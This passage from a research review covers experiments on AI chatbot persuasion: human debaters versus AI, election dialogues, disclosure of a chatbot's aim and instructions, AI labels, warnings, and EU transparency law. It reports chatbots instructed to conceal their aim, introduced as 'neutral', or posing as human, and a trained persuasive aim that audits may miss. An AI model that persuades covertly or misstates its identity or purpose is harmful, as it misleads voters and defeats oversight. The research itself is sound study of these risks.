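| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others because it compares the coached debaters with AI in the same experiment, while the other rows pool AI's results from three experiments. Compared with AI in the same experiment, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching.

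Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, look up how far each of their conversations had moved the target, and see what the AI would have written at any stage. Their estimated effect rose by one point, which could easily be chance.

No individual did better than the AI either. The highest estimate for any person was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for the AI. The estimation method pulls each person towards the group average, which could hide an unusually persuasive person. But when Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues removed that adjustment, only three of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance.

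The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when its replies were made shorter and slower. In the first experiment, debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The researchers therefore tested a version of the AI with replies of about the debaters' length and a delay of about 92 seconds. The estimated difference between this version and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

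The constrained AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Targets' ratings of how much they learned and how strong the arguments were each fell by nearly 12 points, about twice as much as their ratings of feeling understood or enjoying the chat. They also found the constrained AI more human-like, but this did not make up for the lost information.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues conclude that AI's advantage comes from the volume of information it can deliver. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion, but their figures suggest that other factors matter too. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a new total of four or five. The constrained AI made more than twice as many claims and was no more persuasive, so the debaters seem to have persuaded more per claim. The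 researchers also limited length and speed together, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of reading less from that of having more time to think of objections.

Targets were poor judges of whether the information was true. The share of inaccurate claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with their sense that the partner had lied or made things up. If targets can't detect false claims from the content, they may rely more on what they know about the source, which in this experiment was very little.

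Most of the effect had faded when 2,782 targets rated their policies again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among these targets, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically insignificant 0.4.

### Voters in three elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested views that people might hold more firmly. They recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, 1,530 Canadians before the 2025 federal election and 2,118 Poles before the 2025 presidential election. They randomly assigned the AI to argue for one of the two leading candidates. In the American experiment, participants named the issue or personal quality that mattered most to them, explained why, and had a three-round conversation about it.

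The AI had information on whom the participant intended to vote for and how likely they were to vote. In the United States, it had a second aim: to encourage its own candidate's supporters to vote and discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting. The attempts at discouragement had no significant effect.

In the peer review file for the paper submitted as *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one referee wrote that the attempts at persuasion shifted candidate preference by about 2 points out of 100 in the United States and 10 in Canada and Poland. Voting intentions moved as well. After talking with the AI that supported Kamala Harris, Americans were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than after talking with the one that supported Donald Trump. The equivalent figure was 8.4 points for Mark Carney in Canada and 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski in Poland.

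These numbers compare two AIs that pushed in opposite directions, so they are not comparable to the 9 points from the British policy experiments. The change from before to after the conversation was smaller, at 2.1 percentage points for Harris and 5.0 for Carney.

A separate experiment with about 500 people in Massachusetts concerned a policy, a ballot question on legalising psychedelic drugs. Views shifted by about 10 to 23 points, depending on the group. In their replies to the referees, the researchers suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that further facts made little difference. The larger shifts on psychedelics fit this explanation, but the experiments did not test it.

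The AI became less persuasive when Lin and colleagues told it to avoid facts and evidence. In Canada, for example, the increase in intended votes for Pierre Poilievre fell from 7.2 percentage points to 2.5. In Poland, telling the AI not to personalise its messages made no significant difference. Both results agree with the British experiments, even though the conversations in Canada and Poland were about candidates.

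### What the researchers told the targets

According to the supplement to the voter study, Lin and colleagues told participants in the American experiment that the purpose of the dialogue was to see how humans and AI interact. They asked participants to be open and honest, and described the AI as "neutral and non-judgemental". Participants learned only in the debriefing that the researchers had explicitly instructed the AI to change their preference and their interest in voting, and that they should not treat its messages as impartial advice.

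Introducing the AI as "neutral" goes further than leaving out its aim. Someone about to discuss an election will naturally take the word to mean that the AI favours neither side, though it might describe only the AI's manner. The supplement describes the Canadian procedure as similar and lists several changes, none of them to this introduction. The section on the Polish procedure does not repeat the wording.

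| Study | What the researchers told targets beforehand | Clues to the aim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | The study might involve a conversation with an AI | The AI argues for the policy that the target has just rated |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026 | Nothing about whether the partner was a person or an AI | The partner argues for the policy that the target has just rated |
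| Lin and colleagues, United States | They would talk with a neutral AI, so that researchers could see how humans and AI interact | The AI argues for one candidate |
| Moore and colleagues, belief-tracing study | Instructions written for the target's role in the dialogue | The AI takes the opposite side, and the target rates the belief again after each of its messages |

The right-hand column shows why "hidden" is a matter of degree. In two conversations that Lin and colleagues print, the target could have worked out which candidate the AI preferred without a debriefing. In one, the AI offers to explore "why Donald Trump might be a better fit for your concerns". In the other, from Poland, it urges support for Karol Nawrocki. It also cites the voter's own rating of 89 out of 100 for the likelihood of voting as a sign that they take the choice seriously, which reveals that it has seen the survey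 answers.

Participants could not work out that the AI's side had been assigned at random. A voter who believes the AI is neutral and then hears it argue for Trump may conclude that it weighed the candidates and found him better, which is a much stronger reason to listen than an assignment to argue for him. Even a target who guesses the direction correctly can therefore be wrong about why the AI is arguing that way. The same is true of the British experiments, where the model would defend whichever statement it was given.

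The aim was easier to guess in the belief-tracing study, in which Moore and colleagues had GPT-5 argue with people about general claims, such as that social media make people stupid, or about decisions in their own lives. GPT-5 supported the claim if the target's first rating was 50 or below and opposed it otherwise. A target who meets disagreement in every message, and has to report after each one whether their belief has changed, has good reason to suspect that GPT-5 is trying to change it.

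GPT-5 moved targets more than a conversation on an unrelated topic did, even though the setting gave them strong reason to suspect persuasion. Moore and colleagues sorted 84 targets into two groups by how their ratings changed over time. One group of 44 barely moved, ending about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side. The other 40 ended about 44 points closer, after a large early jump and a partial drift back. This sorting method will find a high and a low group even if the shifts are spread evenly, so these may not be two distinct kinds of people, but some people clearly moved a long way. We don't know whether they would have moved further in a less obvious setting, because the study had no group that discussed the same claims with fewer clues.

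## What changes when the target is shown the model's aim and instructions?

A chatbot moved people's policy views about half as far when they first read its aim and part of its instructions. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, support for the assigned policy rose by 6.3 points out of 100 in that group. It rose by 13.1 points among people who read only that their partner was an AI, and by 12.6 among people who read nothing about their partner. The earlier British studies had no such comparison, because they hid the model's aim from every target.

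### What each group saw

The 509 people in the no-notice group went straight to a plain chat window. The 494 people in the label group first saw a card with the European Commission's official "AI generated" badge. Banners above and below the chat window repeated the label throughout the conversation.

The 497 people in the instructions group saw the same card, plus the chatbot's aim, its order to conceal that aim, and part of its instructions. A final note warned that the chatbot would use facts, evidence, data and expert opinions to persuade them. The banners were changed to "AI-generated content — this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." Participants had to wait at least ten seconds before they could continue past either card.

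In the invented housing example, Dana would have known before the conversation began that the chatbot would try to get her to support the flats without admitting it. When it gave her figures on rents or car ownership, she could have asked herself why it had chosen them.

The chatbot was not told which group a person was in, and the transcripts show no sign that it treated the groups differently. Its opening messages were about equally long in all three groups, and it made about two checkable claims per message in each. But participants could mention the card themselves, so the conversations may still have differed between groups. In one conversation in the instructions group, the chatbot described its assigned role instead of replying. In five others, spread over all three groups, it declined to persuade and offered a neutral comparison.

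### How far views moved

The 6.8-point difference between the instructions group and the label group (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3) is adjusted for people's starting views. The difference between the instructions group and the no-notice group was almost the same. Since people in the label group also knew they were talking to an AI, the reduction must come from what the longer card and its banners added.

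The experiment supports the 6.8-point gap better than the claim that disclosure halved the effect. No group chatted about an unrelated subject, so part of every shift may come from answering the same questions twice. If that part were two points, the gap would stay the same, but disclosure would have removed about 61% of the real effect instead of 52%.

The label on its own made no visible difference. The group shown only the label moved half a point further than the no-notice group, but it had also started 1.7 points lower, and people who start lower tend to move further. Adjusting for starting position shrinks the difference to 0.06 points.

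A difference close to zero doesn't prove that a label is ineffective, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can rule out any effect large enough to matter. Before collecting the data, they set the limit at 3.7 points in either direction. They could reject both a reduction and an increase of that size or larger. Because each of these two tests allows a 5% chance of error, the matching interval is a 90% interval, which runs from −1.97 to 2.08 points. If the true effect were at the lower end, the label would have removed only about a sixth of the shift in the no-notice group.

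In the label group, 97.8% correctly remembered the label afterwards, so people had not simply overlooked it. In the group shown the model's aim, 79.1% remembered that disclosure, although it was in a highlighted box and the banners repeated it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used these recall rates to estimate the disclosure's effect on people who took it in. Since 1.4% of the label group wrongly remembered seeing such a disclosure, the longer card raised recall by 77.7 percentage points. Dividing the unadjusted gap of 6.66 points by 0.777 gives 8.57 points. This estimate is correct only if the card had no effect on people who later failed to recall it. That is doubtful, because someone can read a warning, argue with the chatbot for several minutes and then forget what made them suspicious. The true figure for attentive readers may be closer to the original 6.8 points.

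The gap also changed little in checks on data quality. A detector of AI-written text flagged 92 participants who had probably used a language model to write some of their answers or messages. Leaving them out widened the gap slightly, to 7.25 points, while leaving out 38 conversations with technical errors narrowed it slightly, to 6.62.

### How people judged the chatbot and the campaign

The table gives the estimated rating for a person in the no-notice group who started at the midpoint of the attitude scale, followed by the effect of each disclosure. Warmth is rated from 0 to 100 and the other items from 1 to 7.

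| Rating | No notice | Label compared with no notice | Instructions compared with label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warmth towards the chatbot | 63.1 | +1.35 | −5.02 |
| "My conversation partner tried to manipulate me" | 2.57 | +0.05 | +0.62 |
| Anger during the chat | 1.72 | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| Looking for flaws and arguing back mentally | 3.45 | +0.15 | +0.49 |
| Acceptability of the campaign's methods | 4.85 | −0.05 | −0.34 |
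| Support for penalties against the campaign | 3.49 | −0.04 | +0.35 |

Showing people the instructions had statistically significant effects on every outcome except anger, while the label had no statistically significant effects. People who had seen the instructions trusted the exchange less and disputed it more. They were also more aware that someone had been trying to persuade them, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr consider a plausible reason for the smaller shift in their views.

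People's chat messages were consistent with their questionnaire answers. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr searched the messages for plain expressions of disagreement, such as "not convinced" or "I doubt". In the instructions group, 15.5% of people used at least one, roughly twice the share in the other groups. They also sent more messages, 3.4 on average compared with 3.0 in the no-notice group, so the smaller shift was not due to people giving up on the conversation early.

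Rauchfleisch and Jungherr consider the worse judgements of the sponsor more worrying for campaigns than the loss of persuasion, but the ratings in the table suggest less reason to worry. Even when shown the chatbot's instructions, which told it to hide its purpose, people on average disagreed that it had tried to manipulate them (about 3.2, where 4 is neutral) and rated the campaign's methods slightly above neutral. These ratings are surprisingly lenient, but some people may see trying to win others over as a normal part of campaigning.

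### Why did the AI label make no difference?

The simplest explanation is that people did not need the label to know they were talking to an AI. Even in the no-notice group, 98% recognised their partner as an AI, and 29.5% remembered seeing an AI label, although there was none. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think people recognised the chatbot by its polished, fact-filled replies.

This also means that the experiment shows only one thing about identity disclosure, that labelling an obvious chatbot doesn't weaken its persuasion. To find out whether it matters that the persuader is an AI, researchers need targets who, without the label, would be unsure or think they were dealing with a person.

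*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) came closer to this with written messages. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read an argument for one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote the arguments, and the researchers corrected factual errors. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written the argument, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't mention an author to the rest. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average.

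Without a label, only 31% of readers thought an AI had written the message, while 39% thought a person had and the rest were unsure. The AI label therefore gave many people new information, and nearly 95% of those who saw it believed it, but it made almost no difference to their views. Because both labels included the word "expert", the study can't show how people would respond to a plain AI label. The difference between the labels may also matter more to older participants, who moved about three points less when the label named an AI instead of a human expert.

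Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, report a study with 5,198 participants. In conversations with some of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. It told some of these people that it was a human and others that it was an AI. Other participants watched a video of a teacher making the same case or a video on an unrelated subject.

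Compared with the unrelated video, the chats raised support by 0.363 points on a five-point scale. Having the chatbot pose as a human changed this effect by 0.00 points, with a standard error of 0.033, so a true difference of more than about 0.065 points, or just under a fifth of the effect, is unlikely. After five weeks, the chats' effect had fallen to 0.206 points, and the two versions of the chatbot still didn't differ significantly. If many people saw through the claim to be human, however, the comparison would underestimate how much the chatbot's identity matters.

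Studies of conspiracy beliefs disagree about this. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that the participant held. They introduced the model to their 955 participants as either an AI or an "expert", a word that could mean a human or an AI. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5, with no significant difference between the two introductions. Among participants given the "expert" introduction, 45% later wrote about their partner in terms that clearly referred to a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell.

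Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 7 points when the chatbot arguing against it was introduced as an AI and by nearly 13 when it was introduced as a human. The participants were 554 Americans and Britons, recruited for their negative views of COVID-19 vaccines, who believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. The chatbot was Claude Sonnet 4, and in the human conditions it was introduced as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make these roles believable, the researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours.

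Part of that difference may come from exclusions. The researchers removed 87 people from the human-label group, leaving about 180, because they doubted that they were talking with a human. Nobody was removed from the AI-label group for this reason. Those removed could well have been more sceptical than those who stayed. If they had been included and their beliefs had not changed at all, the average fall in the human-label group would have been a little under 9 points, close enough to the AI-label group's 7 that chance could explain the gap. This assumption is pessimistic, but it shows how much the result depends on the exclusions.

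The human labels may also have changed what people believed about the persuader's aim. A student or a trainee practising difficult conversations seems to have no stake in the outcome, and participants did rate the supposed humans as more neutral than the AI. Ballot and colleagues acknowledge that these unusually neutral roles, rather than distrust of AI, could explain the difference. If so, an identity label can affect persuasion by suggesting an aim, even if people don't care much who or what is talking.

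| Study | Comparison | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Policy chat: AI label or no label | 0.1 points more persuasion with the label (90% interval −2.0 to 2.1) |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Policy message: AI label or no label | 0.1 points more with the AI label (−1.7 to 2.0) |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Policy message: AI label or human label | 1.0 point less with the AI label (−0.8 to 2.9) |
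| Chen and colleagues | Policy chat: chatbot identifies as AI or human | 0.00 points on a five-point scale |
| Boissin and colleagues | Chat about unsupported beliefs: "AI" or "expert" | Not significant |
| Ballot and colleagues | Chat about COVID-19 conspiracy beliefs: AI or human label | 5.9 points less with the AI label (2.6 to 9.2) |

For policy views, the evidence shows fairly consistently that knowing the persuader is an AI has little effect, even when people have only just learned it. The exception concerns health beliefs among people who already distrusted official advice, and it may not apply to a chat about housing or taxes.

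### Limits of the experiment

The longer card disclosed the aim, the method and the instruction to conceal the aim, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The concealment instruction seems especially important, since it gives people a reason to think badly of the chatbot before it has written anything. It is also the part least likely to appear on a real notice, because a campaign that had to announce its aim would have little reason to tell its chatbot to hide it. A notice that only named the aim might therefore reduce persuasion by less than 6.8 points.

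Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose policies on which people had proved easy to persuade. They took four from each of 15 policy areas, including at least one that leaned towards Labour and one that leaned towards the Conservatives. In the earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the estimated effects for these policies ranged from about 10 to 21 points. This choice made sense because disclosure can't reduce persuasion that isn't happening. When the researchers split the 60 policies in half by persuadability, showing the instructions cut the shift by 6.2 points in the less persuadable half and 7.6 in the other. But even the least persuadable policy came from roughly the top third of the original pool, so the experiment provides no evidence on issues where people are hard to persuade.

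Disclosure was estimated to reduce persuasion on all 60 policies. This agreement is weaker evidence of a consistent effect than it seems, because each policy had only about eight people per group and the analysis therefore pulled the separate estimates strongly towards the overall average.

The experiment used one model and one set of instructions, which told the chatbot to persuade with information. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found that such instructions made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive but OpenAI's models less so. With GPT-4.1, a plain instruction to persuade raised the share of people on the chatbot's side by 17 percentage points, and the information instructions raised it by 13. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot was also an OpenAI model,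 so other instructions might have made it more persuasive. Once people know the chatbot's aim, one that tells personal stories might lose more or less of its effect than one that gives information.

Participants also saw the card only once, and people may take less notice of such warnings after seeing many of them. Participants could not refuse the conversation without leaving the study, and only 15 of the 1,025 people who reached one of the cards quit before the chat began. Outside an experiment, many people might close the window as soon as they read that a chatbot has been instructed to change their opinion, which would reduce the campaign's influence further. But a campaign would not normally make people look at the notice for ten seconds, and some would click past it unread. The 6.8 points are the effect on people who are made to look at the notice and then stay to talk.

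### What European law requires people to be told

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, two days after Rauchfleisch and Jungherr finished collecting their data. Under the first paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 50* text, providers must design chatbots so that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. This information must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

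The duty doesn't apply when the AI's nature is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) restrict this exception to cases where almost no doubt remains, and count children, older people and people with little experience of AI as part of a public audience. A campaign chatbot open to everyone would therefore probably need a notice, even if 98% of people recognised it as AI without help. The guidelines are not binding, but their reasoning suggests caution about applying the 98% figure to the public, since it comes from people who regularly take part in online studies.

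The European Commission expects that a single prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough. It recommends reminders in riskier settings, but warns against showing so many that people stop noticing them. The notice must make clear that the partner is artificial, but Article 50 does not require it to say what the system is trying to achieve or which side it will take. Under the Commission's guidelines, AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating, should also disclose on whose behalf they act. If a campaign's chatbot counted as an agent, people would learn who was behind it, but not what instructions it had.

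Written arguments like those in the study by Gallegos and colleagues fall under another paragraph. Anyone who uses AI professionally to produce text informing the public on matters of public interest must disclose that an AI generated it. Disclosure is not required if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A campaign could therefore publish an AI-written argument without a label if a staff member had properly reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility for it.

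Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that these rules require the wrong disclosure, or at least too little. The rules require disclosure that the system is an AI, but participants in their study responded only to its persuasive intent. They suggest keeping the AI label and adding a disclosure of intent, using the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) on political advertising as a template. That regulation has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*.

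Under that regulation, a political advertisement must carry a prominent label identifying it as one and naming its sponsor. Where relevant, the label must also name the election or law the advertisement concerns and disclose whether the sponsor used personal data to choose the audience. A fuller notice gives details such as the amount spent. People can therefore learn that a message has a political purpose and that someone paid for it, which Article 50 does not require anyone to disclose.

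Rauchfleisch and Jungherr write that the European Union regulation does not govern AI chatbots. It has no rules written for them, but its definition of political advertising is broad enough that they may not be excluded. The definition covers messages spread "by any means" for a political party or candidate, and messages designed to influence votes or legislation, normally for payment or as part of a campaign. The regulation also lists a message's objective among the features that help decide whether it is political advertising. A party that hired a firm to run a chatbot arguing for its housing bill might well meet the definition. A court would still have to decide whether replies written for one person at a time count as an advertisement.

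The template also has a more practical problem. Everyone in the experiment, including the no-notice group, had read that the chat was outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy". That is roughly the information on a political advertising label, minus the sponsor's name, and their views still moved by about 13 points. The experiment didn't vary this introduction, so we can't tell whether it reduced persuasion. But the reduction that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did measure came from disclosing the chatbot's instructions. Their findings therefore support requiring that disclosure, which goes further than the advertising regulation, more clearly than they support extending the regulation to chatbots.

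Such a rule would also weaken persuasion that people might benefit from. An automated fact-check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's claims as accurate, with little difference between the groups, so the people who saw the instructions were mostly resisting correct information, though correct information can still be one-sided. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that governments and other institutions may want to use chatbots to inform people and build support, and would lose persuasiveness and goodwill just as any other campaign would. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how one weighs people's interest in knowing what a source is trying to do against the value of what it tells them.

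### Can a deployer misstate its purpose?

The card in the experiment was true, and participants had no particular reason to doubt it. Outside the laboratory, whoever runs the chatbot would write the card, and could describe a one-sided chatbot as an information service or state a milder aim than the real one. A false notice could be worse than none if it made people less wary. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that their proposal depends on honest reporting, and conclude that disclosures of purpose should be binding and open to audit.

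The European Union's advertising regulation requires sponsors to declare truthfully whether they are buying political advertising, and makes them responsible for the accuracy of the information they supply. Firms that provide advertising services must make sponsors correct obvious errors. If a publisher learns that the required information is wrong and can't get it corrected promptly, it must withhold or withdraw the advertisement. Publishers must generally keep their transparency notices for seven years so that authorities can check them later.

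These duties mostly concern facts that contracts and payments can confirm, such as who paid and how much. A chatbot's purpose is harder to verify. Its written instructions are the best available evidence, and an auditor could compare the instructions on the card with those on the server. That would catch a campaign that published one set of instructions and used another, but not a persuasive aim that comes from training. Hackenburg and colleagues have shown that developers can train models to choose the replies most likely to change a user's mind, and such a model could run on harmless-looking instructions. To check its purpose, an auditor would have to talk with it about many policies, taking both sides, and see which way it tried to persuade them.

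## Does a general warning work as well as naming the aim?

A general warning can be given without knowing what a particular chatbot is for, so it doesn't depend on the deployer stating the chatbot's purpose truthfully. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested one in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. In their second experiment, people who had read that language models can be prompted to persuade moved 3.2 points less than people who had read nothing. The reduction was 3.5 points for people who also learned which side the model would take. The two warnings differed by only 0.3 points, but the experiment was too small to show that they work equally well.

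### Two experiments with a short warning

Participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced. They also read that some errors are unintentional, but that models can have aims other than informing people. Someone can prompt a model to persuade or manipulate, and it may then select information that favours one side. The warning did not mention the model that participants were about to talk with, so its intent to persuade them remained hidden.

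The two experiments included 3,208 Americans. In the first, 1,992 people discussed housing with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to use either facts or emotional appeals. Before and after the conversation, they gave four ratings, including one of denser building in their own neighbourhood. They also chose whether $100 should go to a charity that fights gentrification or to one that promotes zoning reform. Orchinik and Rand averaged the five answers, counting the donation as 0 or 100.

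In the second experiment, 1,216 people talked with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 questions adapted from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters. The topics included the minimum wage, the death penalty and support for Israel. One group read nothing beforehand and another read the general warning. A third group read the general warning plus a passage saying that the AI had been instructed to persuade them to agree (or disagree) with the question instead of giving a balanced view.

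| Experiment | Warning | Reduction in the shift | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Housing, GPT-4.1 | General | 1.81 points | 0.74 to 2.89 |
| 15 topics, Grok 4.5 | General | 3.23 points | −0.04 to 6.51 |
| 15 topics, Grok 4.5 | General, plus the direction | 3.50 points | 0.06 to 6.93 |

In the second experiment, one warning's interval just includes zero and the other's just excludes it, which is no reason to prefer the longer warning. The two estimates differ by 0.27 points. The published test of that difference implies a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 95% interval extends roughly 3 points either side of the estimated difference. Naming the direction could therefore have nearly doubled the effect of the general warning, or cancelled most of it. A study would need well over ten times as many people in these groups to reliably detect a difference of one point.

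There is good reason to expect a small difference, though, because after one or two replies most people could see which side the model was arguing for. It argued against each participant's starting position, or for a side that Orchinik and Rand chose at random if the participant began between 40 and 60. The extra passage mainly added certainty that the model was following an instruction. No group read that passage alone, so the experiment doesn't show how well naming the aim would work without the general lesson about language models.

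In the second experiment, 7.9% of the unwarned group dropped out after assignment, compared with 10.3% of those who read the general warning and 11.6% of those who also learned the direction. These differences were not statistically significant, although the last came close. If the people who left were the ones most put off by the warning, results from those who stayed would understate its effect.

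### Why is the reduction 48% and not 24%?

Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced the shift by 48.1%, with a 95% interval from 36.8% to 59.5%. But they also report a combined reduction of 2.06 points and an average shift of 8.42 points without a warning, which imply a reduction of only 24%.

The 48.1% and 24% figures differ because of the order of the calculation. To get 48.1%, the researchers split the data into 32 comparisons. Two came from the housing experiment, one for each style of argument, and 30 came from pairing the 15 topics with the two warnings. They divided each reduction by the shift in the matching unwarned group, then averaged the percentages. The 24% comes from dividing one overall average by another, and those two averages weight the experiments differently.

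Dividing the average reduction in points by the average shift without a warning can misstate the warning's effect if the two averages weight topics differently. In an invented example, a warning halves the shift from 4 points to 2 on housing and from 12 points to 6 on other topics. The average reduction gives more weight to the more precise estimate. If housing gets nine-tenths of the weight, the average reduction is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4 points. If the average shift without a warning weights both equally, it is 8 points. Dividing 2.4 by 8 gives a 30% reduction, although the warning halved the shift in both cases.

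The real figures probably follow this pattern. The housing estimate is about three times as precise as the estimates from the second experiment, which would give it around nine times the weight, and the combined 2.06 points is close to the housing result of 1.81. The interval for the 8.42 points is wide, from 0.5 to 16.3, which suggests that the unwarned shift varied a lot. When it does, the averaging method weights the experiments more evenly.

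So 48% is the better estimate of the share of the shift that a warning removes, provided that share is similar across topics. Orchinik and Rand found no significant variation across topics, but the second experiment had only about 27 people for each combination of topic and warning, too few to reveal much. The effect in points is also useful because the percentage can make a small effect sound large. A warning that "halves persuasion" may prevent a shift of only two or three points on a 100-point scale.

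The true share may be larger than 48%, because some of the shift among people who weren't warned is probably not persuasion. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one the second time, and since the model usually argued against their starting position, that drift counts as movement toward the model's side.

The general warning removed about the same share of the shift as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's full card, which removed about 52%. The card removed far more in points, 6.8 against roughly 2 to 3.5, but the policies they chose left a larger shift to remove. The two experiments also differ in country, model and wording, so the similar percentages are at best a hint that the short warning produces most of the full card's effect.

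Orchinik and Rand also asked about trust in generative AI in general. Trust fell by 0.83 points more among warned participants than among the others, with an interval from 2.35 points more to 0.69 points less. They conclude that the warning protected people against political persuasion specifically, without reducing their trust in the technology. This seems reasonable, but it leaves open whether warned people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones or were less persuaded by both.

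### The same caution weakens accurate corrections

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that a warning made a model less persuasive even though it was arguing for expert opinion. In December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, or that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. Participants had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4.1, which they knew as ChatGPT. The researchers told the model to persuade them of the economists' view, to be truthful and not to make up evidence.

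Before the chat, one group saw a blank waiting screen. Two groups read that ChatGPT had learned from material that leaned towards the party they opposed, and that its answers might be biased as a result. Republicans read about mainstream media and progressive websites, and Democrats read about cable news and conservative websites. The stronger of these two warnings also included facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with Donald Trump (for Democrats) or Nancy Pelosi (for Republicans). A fourth group read an even-handed notice that developers design these systems to be balanced and work to reduce bias, that no system is perfectly neutral, and that people should treat the answers as help and not as the final word.

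Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 in the group without a notice, by 0.86 after the strong party warning, and by 0.93 after the lighter one. The strong warning therefore reduced persuasion by 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%) and the lighter one by 23% (9% to 35%). The strong warning also reduced the share of people who gave up the belief entirely or went over to the economists' statement, from 34.4% without a notice to 22.1%.

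The even-handed notice changed the result by 0.026 points, or about 2% of the shift. The interval around this estimate includes reductions of up to about 17%, so a modest effect is possible, but both party warnings had significantly larger effects.

DiGiuseppe and Robison had another model compare transcripts in pairs and judge which participant was more argumentative or more dismissive. People who had read the strong warning wrote more and were judged more argumentative. They weren't detectably more dismissive, so they seem to have kept engaging with the model's arguments while disputing them more. They also rated the model as less persuasive, were less willing to use AI to challenge their views again, and trusted AI chatbots slightly less.

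The party warnings weakened the correction without giving people any information about whether the economics was right, which is a real drawback of warnings. Republicans and Democrats talked with the same model but read opposite accounts of its slant, each assembled from true or plausible details. In the debriefing, the researchers told participants that research on the direction of such biases is still inconclusive. A politician who dislikes what chatbots tell voters could use the same technique, and the experiment suggests that one paragraph is enough to reduce the correction by about a quarter.

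How bad that is depends partly on whether the economists are right. Some of the six statements mix fact and judgement. One "misconception" is that the federal government should cut spending when it faces financial difficulties, as a household would. A person could hold that view for reasons other than a factual mistake. The harm is clearer for a claim such as tax cuts paying for themselves, which is about what happens to revenue.

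### Telling conspiracy believers what the AI will try to do

Plainly announcing the aim made little visible difference in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), which studied conspiracy beliefs rather than policy views. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found credible, explained why, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4 then argued against it with reasons and evidence. The first experiment, with 1,290 believers, changed one feature of this procedure at a time.

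In the "Overt" condition, participants learned beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. In the "Adversarial" condition, the researchers presented the exchange as a debate with the AI. They wanted to test whether the method works only when the AI appears neutral or friendly, as it did in the original experiment.

| Condition | People | Average fall in belief | Difference from the standard version | 95% interval for the difference |
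| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 333 | 10.9 points | – | – |
| Overt | 132 | 9.1 points | 1.8 points less | 6.1 less to 2.5 more |
| Adversarial | 131 | 11.9 points | 0.7 points more | 3.6 less to 4.9 more |

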